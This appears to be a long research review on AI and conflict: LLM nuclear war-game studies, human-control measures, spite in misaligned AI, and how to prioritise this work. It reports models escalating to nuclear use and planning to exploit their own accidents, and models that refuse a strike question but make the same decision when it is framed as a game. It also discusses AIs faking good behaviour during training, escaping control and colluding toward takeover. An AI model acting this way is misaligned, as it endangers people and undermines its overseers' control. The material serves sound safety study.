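Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced an action with one up to three steps more escalatory. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintentional.

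At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, though it had already chosen extreme actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear threats and attacks.

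GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in the games without deadlines would have made it seem much safer than it was.

### Did the rules start the war?

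Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side with the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side won when it got far enough ahead. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. The instructions also made one side the aggressor, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that acted on these rules had good reason never to concede.

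League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, present evidence for this criticism. They had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red got extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their own moves, while Payne's had them choose from a menu, so League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

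Another explanation, which they attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from a large literature on deterrence and coercion and from much less writing on how crises end peacefully. The rules can't explain everything, since models behaved differently under the same rules. In one of Payne's scenarios, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Researchers could separate the explanations by having each model play four versions of one game many times, with and without an assigned objective and with and without a menu.

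Even if the objectives given to models are the main cause of escalation, that is only partly reassuring, because an officer who asks a model for a plan will normally state an objective, and "settle the dispute on our terms" is a fairly ordinary one.

The referee can also distort a game. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists five dangers, including "escalation-through-adjudication", where a language model that decides what happens next makes the crisis worse, such as by describing an ambiguous naval exercise as an attack. This could be a problem for Rivera and colleagues' design, but less so for Payne's, where fixed formulas determined the gains and losses.

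### 380,000 answers about nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead of running a game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers gave eight models every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order.

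The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of their answers about escalation, and recommended either threatening to use them or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

This figure isn't directly comparable with Payne's 95%, because it is a share of answers and his is a share of games. Payne's games involved about 31 choices each. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, 47% of games would include at least one. Counting games instead of answers could therefore explain a large part of the gap. The rest could come from Payne's rules, his models or the way threats build up over a game.

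The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The average share of nuclear options was 31% when the models advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

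Jensen and colleagues' design is good for comparing models and wordings, but it can't show what an adviser would do after a rival responds, and it includes no human answers for comparison. Its fixed menu also leaves out compromises. When the researchers allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often to combine options or attach conditions.

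The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same final decision in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the results, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

### Testing and training the advisers

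Testing a model before use is the easiest way to find some of these problems. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the answers, varying the country and testing the complete system an organisation will use, including its documents and tools. Payne's results suggest also testing each model with and without deadlines. Matlin wants an auditable safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can check, before anyone lets a war game with language models influence policy.

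Finding rare failures takes many tests. If a model recommends a disastrous attack once in 1,000 cases, 100 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. It takes about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and real crises may differ from all of them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* argues that no current method can verify that an advanced model won't cause a catastrophic escalation. Evaluation can therefore justify rejecting a model more easily than trusting one.

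Developers could also train models to give less escalatory advice. The closest measured evidence comes from changing the prompt rather than the training. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a dispute over Greenland and counted how often they chose military posturing, economic pressure, harsher rhetoric or leaving the alliance. Framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced these choices, while priming the models to use coercion increased them in all eight. An instruction can therefore help, but someone else may undo its effect with a later one.

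Training may be more durable, though not reliably so. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, but he can't prove it, and the restraint largely disappeared when the model faced a deadline. In the study with Japanese prompts, some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but made the same decision when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game.

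Training a model always to recommend backing down could encourage opponents to attack. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against other models, partly because those models had learned that they could attack it safely. It would be better to train models to give advice that compares the harms of fighting and conceding, and includes a way for both sides to stop. None of these studies measures whether training can produce such advice.

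### Keeping people able to stop

Limits on delegated authority restrict what an automated system may do without approval. For example, a country could let its system shoot down incoming missiles but not attack the place that launched them. Suppose neither system in the earlier flash war example may respond with more than three times the strength of the first attack. They reach that limit after about a minute, leaving the officers four minutes to understand the situation before anything worse happens. The limit works fully only if both sides have one, and each has a reason to keep its exact limit secret so the other can't attack just below it.

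All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes this non-binding consensus but warns that AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control may give leaders false confidence in the information they use.

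Human approval is much less useful if the person just accepts the AI's conclusion. In research at Wharton, a US business school, people relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong (Defense One, 2026). Suppose a system raises 100 false alarms a year. An officer who checks the original evidence might reject 95 of them, while one who reads only the system's summary might reject 50. Adding a second officer who reads the same summary may not help much, because it could mislead both in the same way. A rule that requires human approval should therefore also require that the person has time and access to the original evidence.

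Hotlines and incident agreements help once something has gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Similar agreements could require countries to report when an autonomous drone malfunctions or to keep such drones a minimum distance from each other's ships.

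The accidents in Payne's games show why such channels could matter. They happened in 86% of the games, a rate that reflects his settings and not the real world, and the other side could never tell an accident from an attack. A hotline would help only if the other side believed the explanation, since a government could also attack and then call it a malfunction. Some of Payne's models even planned to exploit their own accidents. Shared technical records could make an honest explanation easier to believe. Researchers could test this cheaply by adding a hotline to some of Payne's games and access to verified records to others, but none of the studies here measures the effect.

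### The case from present lives

Present dangers alone justify work to keep AI from escalating crises. Armed forces already use AI, and a war would kill people who are alive now. If, for illustration, AI had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a war that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. A programme of testing and incident agreements that cost $10 million a year and lowered that risk by 1% of its current level would save an average of 100 lives a year, at $100,000 each. Regulators in rich countries often spend much more than that to prevent a death.

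The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and reducing the risk by even 1% may be difficult. Defence ministries should pay for most of the work, because they choose the systems and control the evidence. Independent funders can do more good by paying for tests that a ministry or its suppliers might prefer not to publish, and for studies comparing AI with human advisers, of which there are still few.

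### Would anyone survive?

Concern about extinction is also a direct reason to keep AI from escalating crises, because some crises could end in a full nuclear exchange. But most wars wouldn't kill everyone, and even a large nuclear war might leave survivors. The earlier comparison of projects counted no survival benefit from preventing wars, on the assumption that humanity survives them all. If one in 100 of those wars would instead end humanity, Project C, which lowers the risk of war by two percentage points, would lower the risk of extinction by 0.02 points. Project A, which works on extinction directly, lowers it by 0.5 points, 25 times as much. The two projects would reduce extinction risk equally only if one in four of those wars would end humanity.

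Someone focused on preventing extinction should therefore be selective. Keeping AI out of nuclear retaliation and checking the information that reaches leaders during a nuclear alert could matter a lot to them. Preventing drone incidents between two countries without nuclear weapons would matter to them only if the fighting might draw in countries that have them. Both kinds of work are valuable on near-term grounds.

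Managing crises better could also make humanity safer indirectly, even if none of the crises would have led to a nuclear war. Governments that fear a war may hurry to deploy powerful AI without testing it properly, which could raise the risk of losing control of it. How much safer we would be depends on whether governments would use the extra time for testing.

### Why deflecting threats may come first

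A strictly suffering-focused person would still think war is terrible, but in the earlier comparison they valued preventing wars only 1/250 as much as preventing executed threats. A hotline between Washington and Beijing does little to stop an AI from carrying out such a threat much later, while a well-designed surrogate goal might make the threat harmless.

A war that kills everyone would be a catastrophe for the people in it, but a strictly suffering-focused view doesn't count the loss of the happy lives that would have followed. It therefore leaves out most of the extra weight that others give to nuclear war because of the risk of extinction.

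This ranking depends on how likely today's crises are to affect later ones. If a nuclear war brought to power a cruel regime that then controlled advanced AI, preventing the war might also prevent vast suffering. Crisis work could also help if future AIs inherited rules that limit automatic retaliation. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering but also cares strongly about present people could reasonably support both kinds of work.

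### What survivors could lose

An upside-focused person also cares about wars that leave survivors but permanently damage the future. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of ending humanity and a further 10% chance of leaving a dictatorship that halves the value of everything that follows. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the expected loss is 1 from extinction and 5 from dictatorship. Preventing the war is then worth six times as much as removing its extinction risk alone. Project C would be worth about a quarter as much as Project A, instead of 1/25.

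These numbers don't include other losses, such as a civilisation that stays free but is poorer and never fully recovers. They also hold only if the peace is a good one, and a crisis may end without fighting because one government uses AI to frighten the other into lasting concessions. Upside-focused people therefore have a particular reason to support hotlines, waiting periods and limits on automatic retaliation, which slow a crisis down without rewarding the side that threatens more.

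## Why care how a misaligned AI treats its rivals?

Hotlines and limits on automatic retaliation help only while people control their AI systems. One line of conflict research addresses the case where they don't. If developers fail to give a powerful AI the goals they intended, they may still have influenced how it treats other agents. It might be indifferent to other agents, or it might want to hurt them. Researchers propose changing training to make a desire to hurt them less likely.

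Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton set out this proposal in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. It might want to harm everyone, a particular group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes cheats purely to deter cheating isn't spiteful, because it would stop if punishment deterred nobody. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because agents generally try to preserve them, so changing an AI's preferences might have a more lasting effect than teaching it bargaining tactics.

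### What spite does to a bargain

In the earlier example of spite, each agent subtracted part of its rival's payoff from its own. An agent's utility is then x − αy, where x is its own payoff, y is its rival's, and α is the weight it puts on hurting the rival. Suppose a deal in the reservoir dispute would give the first company 40 units and the second 60, while court is worth 30 to each. If the first company's agent has α = 0, it accepts the deal, since 40 is more than 30. If α = 0.5, the agent values the deal at 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10 and court at 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 15, so it goes to court, which leaves its own company 10 units worse off than the deal would have.

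For any α, the agent accepts a share x only if x − α(100 − x) ≥ 30 − 30α, so x must be at least (30 + 70α)/(1 + α).

| α | Least the agent accepts | Width of the bargaining range, one agent spiteful | Width, both equally spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 13.3 | no deal possible |

If the two agents have different weights, an acceptable deal exists only when the product of the weights is at most 1. So one spiteful agent can't rule out every deal if its rival is purely self-interested. But as the spiteful agent's weight grows, the minimum share it will accept rises towards 70, which leaves the other company barely more than it would get in court.

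One side's spite can still cause fights when there is private information. In the earlier example, the first agent chose between a safe offer of 40 units and a low offer that a rival with a strong legal case would refuse. Without spite, the low offer is better if the chance of a weak case is above 57%. With α = 1, the threshold falls to 40%, so an agent that thinks the chance is 50% now makes the low offer and risks a fight it would otherwise have avoided.

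### How training could produce spite

Developers might reward spite without meaning to. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can either earn 3 more or destroy 5 of its rival's. If only its own score counts, it should earn the 3. If developers keep whichever agent finishes ahead, it should destroy the 5, because that gives it a lead of 5 instead of 3. Selecting the winner therefore favours agents that act as if α = 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* discusses how to avoid this in research tournaments.

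Macé and colleagues describe three other ways an AI could become spiteful. Spite may benefit an agent because rivals concede more to one that seems willing to fight even when fighting would hurt it. An AI that learns from people may copy their grudges. An AI may also generalise badly from training. For example, agents might learn to cooperate because anyone who cheats will face endless punishment. If nobody then cheats, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness.

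Some remedies take little effort. Developers could judge agents on their own scores, filter vengeful examples out of the training data, or replace zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They would also need a way to tell spite from sensible deterrence, because an agent that never punishes cheaters is easy to exploit.

These changes could survive a failure of alignment if developers make them early enough. On the account Macé and colleagues use, an AI first picks up rough motives that happen to earn reward, and these later settle into a more coherent goal. Once the AI understands how training works, it may behave well only to pass, and rewards may no longer change what it wants. Developers would have to reduce spite before then, but they wouldn't need to know exactly what the AI will end up wanting. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When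 is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that training that rewards harming rivals is a reason to expect a more conflict-seeking AI, whatever its other goals.

Developers would still have to predict which early motives a training method produces and whether those motives persist in the AI's final goal. If the order of training makes little difference, they could only choose a less spiteful training objective and hope that the AI adopts it as intended. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that either approach would work.

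### Do early lessons last?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to seek one object and then, in a second stage, another. The researchers then put two objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent went to. Agents kept valuing features of the first object even when the second stage didn't reward them. If the two training objects shared a feature, such as shape, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Swapping the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. The proposal depends on effects like these, but the agents were far too simple to understand that they were being trained, let alone to fake good behaviour.

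Evidence from language models is more relevant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a model from scratch on text of which about 1% was stories and articles about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations. When offered one aligned and one misaligned action, it chose the misaligned one 9% of the time, against 45% for a model trained without the added text. After the models had the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the rates were 9% and 34% with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

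Two other results fit less well with the idea that the earliest training matters most. Adding the text only in the last tenth of the initial training gave most of the benefit. Text about badly behaved AIs raised misaligned choices to 51% at first, but after the further training, the model trained on it did better than the ordinary one. Some other ways of adding such text did cause lasting harm. The questions covered topics such as deception and power-seeking, so the experiment shows that early training can have lasting effects on behaviour but doesn't show that it can remove spite.

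Even a small source of spite in the training data could matter. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues trained models to behave badly on a narrow task and found that the bad behaviour could spread to unrelated tasks. Filtering might not prevent this, because a filter for spiteful language would miss preferences passed on through numbers. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, a model can pick up another model's preferences from number sequences the other model generated, especially if both descend from the same base model.

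Strong pressure during later training might also override early influences. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, which explains the Center on Long-Term Risk's current work on malicious traits, accepts that some traits may be so useful that an AI always learns them under enough optimisation. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests a more direct experiment that compares models trained only on zero-sum games with models that also play cooperative ones. To test the whole proposal, researchers would then have to give both groups the same later training and check whether any difference in spitefulness remained.

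### Are current models spiteful?

In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) had eight models choose how many points to give themselves and a rival model. The table shows one version of the game. The last column gives the values of α for which each option is best, calculated from the utility function above.

| Option | Model gets | Rival gets | Best if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | below 0.17 |
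| B | 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | above 0.75 |

In this version, Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that took many points from the rival, even when it lost points itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B and gave ethical reasons for it, although B gives up one point to take six from the rival. A model that just dislikes being behind would also choose B. The prompt presented the game as an evaluation and included whether the model was leading or lagging, so models could reasonably have thought the aim was to win.

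Other experiments also suggest that the situation matters a great deal. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models became more boastful, inflammatory and aggressive when they were told in the prompt that they were competing, and showed little of this otherwise. In a simulation in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), some agents were instructed to pursue their own survival and reproduction, with no instruction to attack each other. One agent judged another of its own type to be its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly, though the victim never fought back. A coalition of other agents later eliminated the attacker. Its aggression was bad strategy, but not spite in Macé and colleagues' sense, because it attacked to protect its own prospects.

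The evidence on revenge is mixed. *Outraged AI* (2025) let models give up to 9 of their 10 points to wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided 30 points unfairly, and found that emotion influenced their decisions more than the number of points they had to give up. But in the punishment games of *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much an agent punished others in the next. Whether agents targeted generous or selfish players changed with the model's size and the wording of the prompt. These results don't look like a stable desire for revenge.

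Researchers can also produce malicious traits deliberately. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) strengthened features in Llama 3.3 70B linked to narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. The model became much more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but could still understand what others felt. If such features also predict spite, developers could monitor them during training.

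Ordinary training changes how cooperative models are, perhaps without anyone intending it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Across generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% for OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% for Google's models. In a ten-round game, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the last round, when it never cooperated because nobody could punish it any more. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. A misaligned AI that has taken control would also have nobody left to punish it, so tests of spite should include situations where the model no longer gains anything by behaving well.

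### If humanity has already lost

Suppose a misaligned AI has killed everyone and will never meet anyone whose fate we care about. If it fights a second misaligned AI over resources that neither would have used for anything we value, we lose nothing from the waste. We could still want to prevent vast suffering, which a spiteful AI might create because it values harm or wants to punish its rivals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* says it would be better for a misaligned AI to be indifferent than malicious, and calls the study of malicious traits more relevant to s-risks than other AI safety agendas.

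Suppose that alignment fails in 20% of futures, that one in 50 of the resulting AIs would be spiteful enough to cause suffering on this scale, and that better training would prevent a tenth of those cases. That shifts 0.04 percentage points of probability from a terrible future to an empty one. If the terrible future has the value that an executed threat had in the earlier comparison, the gain is 0.4 on the suffering-focused view and 0.04 on the upside-focused view. The upside-focused gain disappears if someone with that view thinks such a future is worthless rather than bad. On near-term and extinction-focused grounds the gain is zero, because everyone is already dead in both futures.

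In this scenario, the case for reducing spite depends on the belief that some futures are much worse than extinction. People can hold that belief without a suffering-focused view, but the work is unlikely to succeed, and few would prioritize it unless they gave great weight to preventing suffering. However, humanity may not lose everything at once, and in that case there are other reasons to reduce spite.

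### While people can still make a deal

Finnveden points out that misaligned AIs might escape human control while people still have a chance of defeating them. Both sides might then do better with a deal than a war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein analyses this situation with Fearon's bargaining model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He considers AIs with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger AI would not need to bargain with us.

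Suppose people and AIs each have a 50% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 40% of the original resources to each side, so both prefer any deal that gives the AIs between 40% and 60%. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. If the AIs think their chance is 65%, they demand at least 52%, and a deal is still possible. If they are also spiteful, with α = 1, they demand at least 62%, which is more than the 60% people will concede, so there is a war. Reducing spite would therefore allow a deal despite larger disagreements about who would win.

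Goldstein looks for causes of war in the balance of power rather than in what particular leaders want, so his own argument doesn't depend on spite. One cause is the fear of a neighbour that is growing stronger, discussed earlier, which could apply here because AIs may soon become much more powerful. Another is that a war may have no natural limits, since AIs may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for their sparing ours. Reducing spite solves neither problem. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, and giving AIs territory or a place in democratic institutions. For someone focused on extinction, making AIs less spiteful is a useful addition to these measures, though it might matter only for a short time.

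Such a person has another reason to care, which applies even if people lose. Finnveden argues that a victorious AI could let humanity live well in our solar system while giving up only a negligible fraction of the resources within its reach. When the AI would give up so little, even slight concern for people or slight spite toward them could decide whether they survive. Saving them is worth a great deal on extinction-focused grounds but much less on upside-focused grounds, since the AI would still use nearly all of the universe for its own purposes.

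### Rivals that share our values

Upside-focused people have more to gain from reducing a misaligned AI's spite if its rival wants what they want. Suppose again that the reservoir's 100 units are the future's resources, and that an aligned AI bargains with a misaligned one. An even split gives the aligned AI 50 units, and a war gives it 30 on average. If spite makes a war 10 percentage points more likely, we lose 2 units on average. Macé and colleagues add that spite could stop aligned AIs from forming an alliance to deter a misaligned one, which also matters to someone focused on extinction.

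Reducing spite could backfire, because misaligned rivals may offer an aligned AI worse deals if they think it has become less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may already have committed to their demands. They consider work on reducing spite only moderately more likely to help than to harm. The risk doesn't arise if the change affects only misaligned AIs, but developers can't know in advance which AIs those will be.

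The rival could also be another civilisation. Finnveden suggests that some aliens, possibly a small fraction, have values that overlap with ours. If one in 100 of the civilisations our AI met shared our values completely, and each of those lost 20 units to spite, the average loss would be 0.2 units per encounter. He also suggests, more speculatively, that helping distant agents with other values may be evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping ours. Neither reason matters to someone who cares only about human survival. For an upside-focused person, both are too uncertain by themselves to justify much work on spite.

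### Agents already at work

The near-term case for this research doesn't require predicting what a future AI will want. A purchasing agent that turns down a good price because the supplier would gain more wastes its owner's money now. Developers have commercial reasons to prevent this, though some customers may like an agent known for holding grudges. The experiments above are also most informative about this kind of use, since they test how models behave under particular prompts, but they don't measure how often deployed agents lose money through spite.

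These reasons support testing agents and correcting the ones that fail, but not research on whether the correction would last if alignment failed. A developer could start by repeating Ramamoorthy and colleagues' game with a prompt making clear that only the model's own points count and nobody will compare scores. A model that still chose C or D would be giving up points to hurt its rival for no apparent benefit, and its developer should find out why before letting it negotiate for anyone.

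## How would priorities change once conflict research competes with other safety work?

A developer can correct a spiteful purchasing agent without giving up much else, but a researcher who spends five years on surrogate goals gives up five years of work on alignment or preventing pandemics.

### Where the next grant does the most good

Where a grant does the most good depends on how much harm each problem would do and how much is already spent on it. Suppose the world spends 100 units on alignment and 5 on preventing AI conflict, and that each doubling of spending on either problem prevents the same share of its harm. A grant of 1 unit would raise alignment spending by 1% or conflict spending by 20%, so it would prevent about 18 times as large a share of the harm from conflict as from misalignment. The grant should therefore go to conflict research if conflict would do more than about 1/18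 as much harm as misalignment.

Suppose that misaligned AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone and leaving a worthless future, and that AIs have a 5% chance of fighting a war that wastes 40% of the future. On the upside-focused view, if a full future is worth 100, the expected loss is 30 from misalignment and 2 from war. Since 2 is slightly more than 1/18 of 30, which is about 1.7, conflict research takes priority by a narrow margin.

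For someone who cares only about survival, alignment is by far the higher priority. If one in 100 of those wars would end humanity, conflict adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but it would have to add about 1.7 to compete with alignment. Alignment is also the higher priority on near-term grounds if the war would kill a tenth of the people alive, a loss of 0.5 on the same scale. That changes only if misaligned AI won't become dangerous for many decades.

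On a suffering-focused view, conflict could easily matter more than misalignment. In an overview of its multi-agent systems research, the Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that preventing catastrophic conflict is more clearly important on downside-focused views than on other views about the long-run future.

These results assume that money buys progress equally well in both fields. If doubling each field's spending prevented only half as large a share of the losses from conflict as of the losses from misalignment, the threshold would rise to 1/9, and alignment would take priority on the upside-focused view too. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that avoiding catastrophic conflict should be easier than avoiding it and also getting everything else people want from AI. But it concedes that general alignment work might be the best way to prevent conflict, and that making a misaligned AI peaceful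 might be harder than preventing misalignment. Because so few people have worked on preventing AI conflict, early projects could be worth funding just to learn how hard it is.

Another option is to align early AI systems first and let them solve the problem of conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that developers may build very capable systems without first building weaker ones that could help, that these helpers may have too little time, or that alignment may fail before anyone has a helper they can trust. The last reply will persuade suffering-focused people more than others, because it matters mostly to those who care what happens after humanity has lost control.

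AI conflict research competes for money with work to prevent war and catastrophe, especially on near-term and extinction-focused grounds. *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that Founders Pledge's programme focused in 2025 on easing competition between the United States, Russia and China, partly by strengthening diplomatic channels. A good channel can help in a crisis whether or not AI caused it. If AI would cause one in five of the wars that such a channel might prevent, a measure aimed only at AI-caused wars has to prevent five times as large a share of them to match it for the same money. Some measures, such as keeping AI out of nuclear retaliation, may do so, but research on bargaining between superintelligent AIs has little chance of competing on near-term grounds.

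### Is more cooperative AI good for everybody?

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that making powerful systems more cooperative is "robustly valuable for everybody" who wants to shape the long-run future. As evidence, it points to the agendas by Dafoe and colleagues and by Critch and Krueger, which were written for reasons different from the Center's own.

Clifton favoured directions for his 2020 agenda that people with other priorities would also value, so its overlap with other agendas shows that shared projects exist, but not how common they are. Suppose someone worried about s-risks has 40 good project ideas, and others would value ten of them. An agenda made up of those ten would suggest that the two groups agree about everything, when they agree about a quarter of the ideas.

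Later choices may have had a similar effect. In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it would devote most of its research to an "externally legible" agenda on language models, to build expertise and work with AI companies and safety researchers. It planned to choose the topic based on tractability, its team's strengths and opportunities for collaboration. Much of its research on when to intervene against s-risks remains unpublished, so outsiders mostly see the work they are likely to value. An organisation's choice of projects can also hide agreement, since it may leave out a project it values because someone else is already doing it.

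The claim also has exceptions. In a comment on Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that if individual AIs are badly aligned, it might be better for them to be bad at coordinating. Suppose two misaligned AIs each have an independent 10% chance of taking over if they act alone, and a 40% chance if they work together. Teaching them to cooperate would raise the risk of a takeover from 19% to 40%. Someone focused on extinction would want to prevent that for the same reason they would want to prevent collusion.

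Most people concerned with the long-run future would want AIs to avoid destructive fights without becoming able to gang up on everyone else. They could all value research toward this goal and still rank it below alignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk has become more cautious and now studies how its own projects might backfire.

### When one side's progress is the other side's risk

So far, the views have mostly differed over how much good a project does. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor describes a disagreement about whether work to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, does good at all.

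If humanity dies out, probably nobody from Earth will settle space. An upside-focused person would consider that the greatest loss. A strictly downside-focused person would regret it less, because a civilisation that spreads through space might create vast suffering. Such a civilisation might also relieve suffering elsewhere, but Gloor thinks there is probably little to relieve because the universe looks empty.

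The effect of preventing a catastrophe is still hard to judge. Gloor guesses that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would have an 80–93% chance of only delaying space settlement. If settlement were otherwise certain, averting the catastrophe would therefore make it 7 to 20 percentage points more likely. But averting it would also avoid a long recovery that might leave survivors with worse values and more hostile politics when they eventually settled space. Gloor tentatively thinks the added risk of vast suffering from settlement outweighs this benefit. He is slightly more confident that making recovery from a collapse more likely would, by itself, increase that risk.

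This doesn't mean that downside-focused people should want extinction or work towards it. Gloor argues that they should not increase the risk of extinction, and should try to reduce future suffering in ways that other people can accept. Most people want humanity to continue, and a person can give suffering great weight while believing they should respect other people's plans.

Unlike a pandemic or nuclear war, an AI that killed everyone might well settle space itself. Preventing this would change who controls the future more than whether anyone settles space. Gloor therefore thinks alignment is probably good on downside-focused views, since an AI that cares about suffering would try to avoid creating it as a by-product.

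Alignment work could be dangerous if it nearly succeeds. An AI designed to create as many happy minds as possible might create miserable ones through a small mistake. An AI that shares human values also gives its rivals a reason to threaten those values. Gloor expects alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers pay little attention to such failures, and strongly positive if they guard against them. For a suffering-focused person, better alignment makes surrogate goals more useful because rivals have more to threaten.

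### A portfolio that both sides can accept

Gloor's solution is to favour projects that do well on both kinds of view and avoid those that harm one side without benefiting the other much more. The numbers below are invented, and we assume that each view counts value on a comparable scale.

| Project | Upside-focused value | Downside-focused value |
|---|---|---|
| Food stores and shelters for surviving a catastrophe | 10 | −2 |
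| Alignment work that guards against the worst failures | 7 | 6 |
| Surrogate goals | 1 | 8 |

Suppose an upside-focused funder and a downside-focused funder can each pay for one project. If each picks its favourite, they fund shelters and surrogate goals, which together are worth 11 to the upside-focused funder and 6 to the downside-focused funder. If both fund the careful alignment work, and the second grant does as much good as the first, the totals are 14 and 12.

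But either funder can gain by breaking the deal, the upside-focused one by going back to shelters and the downside-focused one by going back to surrogate goals. If only the upside-focused funder does so, it gets 17 and the other gets 4. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma, so people who study cooperation between AIs may need to apply some of the same solutions to their own funding. The funders could, for example, publish their grants or make each grant conditional on the other.

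Someone who is unsure which view is right has no reason to cheat. With these numbers, that person should fund the careful alignment work if they think the upside-focused view has between about a 25% and a 73% chance of being right. Comparing value across moral views is harder in practice. Gloor mentions an imagined parliament in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems, and the delegates bargain over what to do.

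Gloor thinks people give too much weight to the argument from option value, which is that we should prevent extinction first and leave the choice between moral views to wiser descendants. Descendants who reflect carefully and correct their mistakes would probably avoid the worst futures anyway. Most of the risk comes from futures where such people never get control, and preventing extinction doesn't by itself put them in control. Gloor still thinks the argument somewhat strengthens the case for preventing extinction, particularly for someone who finds upside-focused views fairly plausible.

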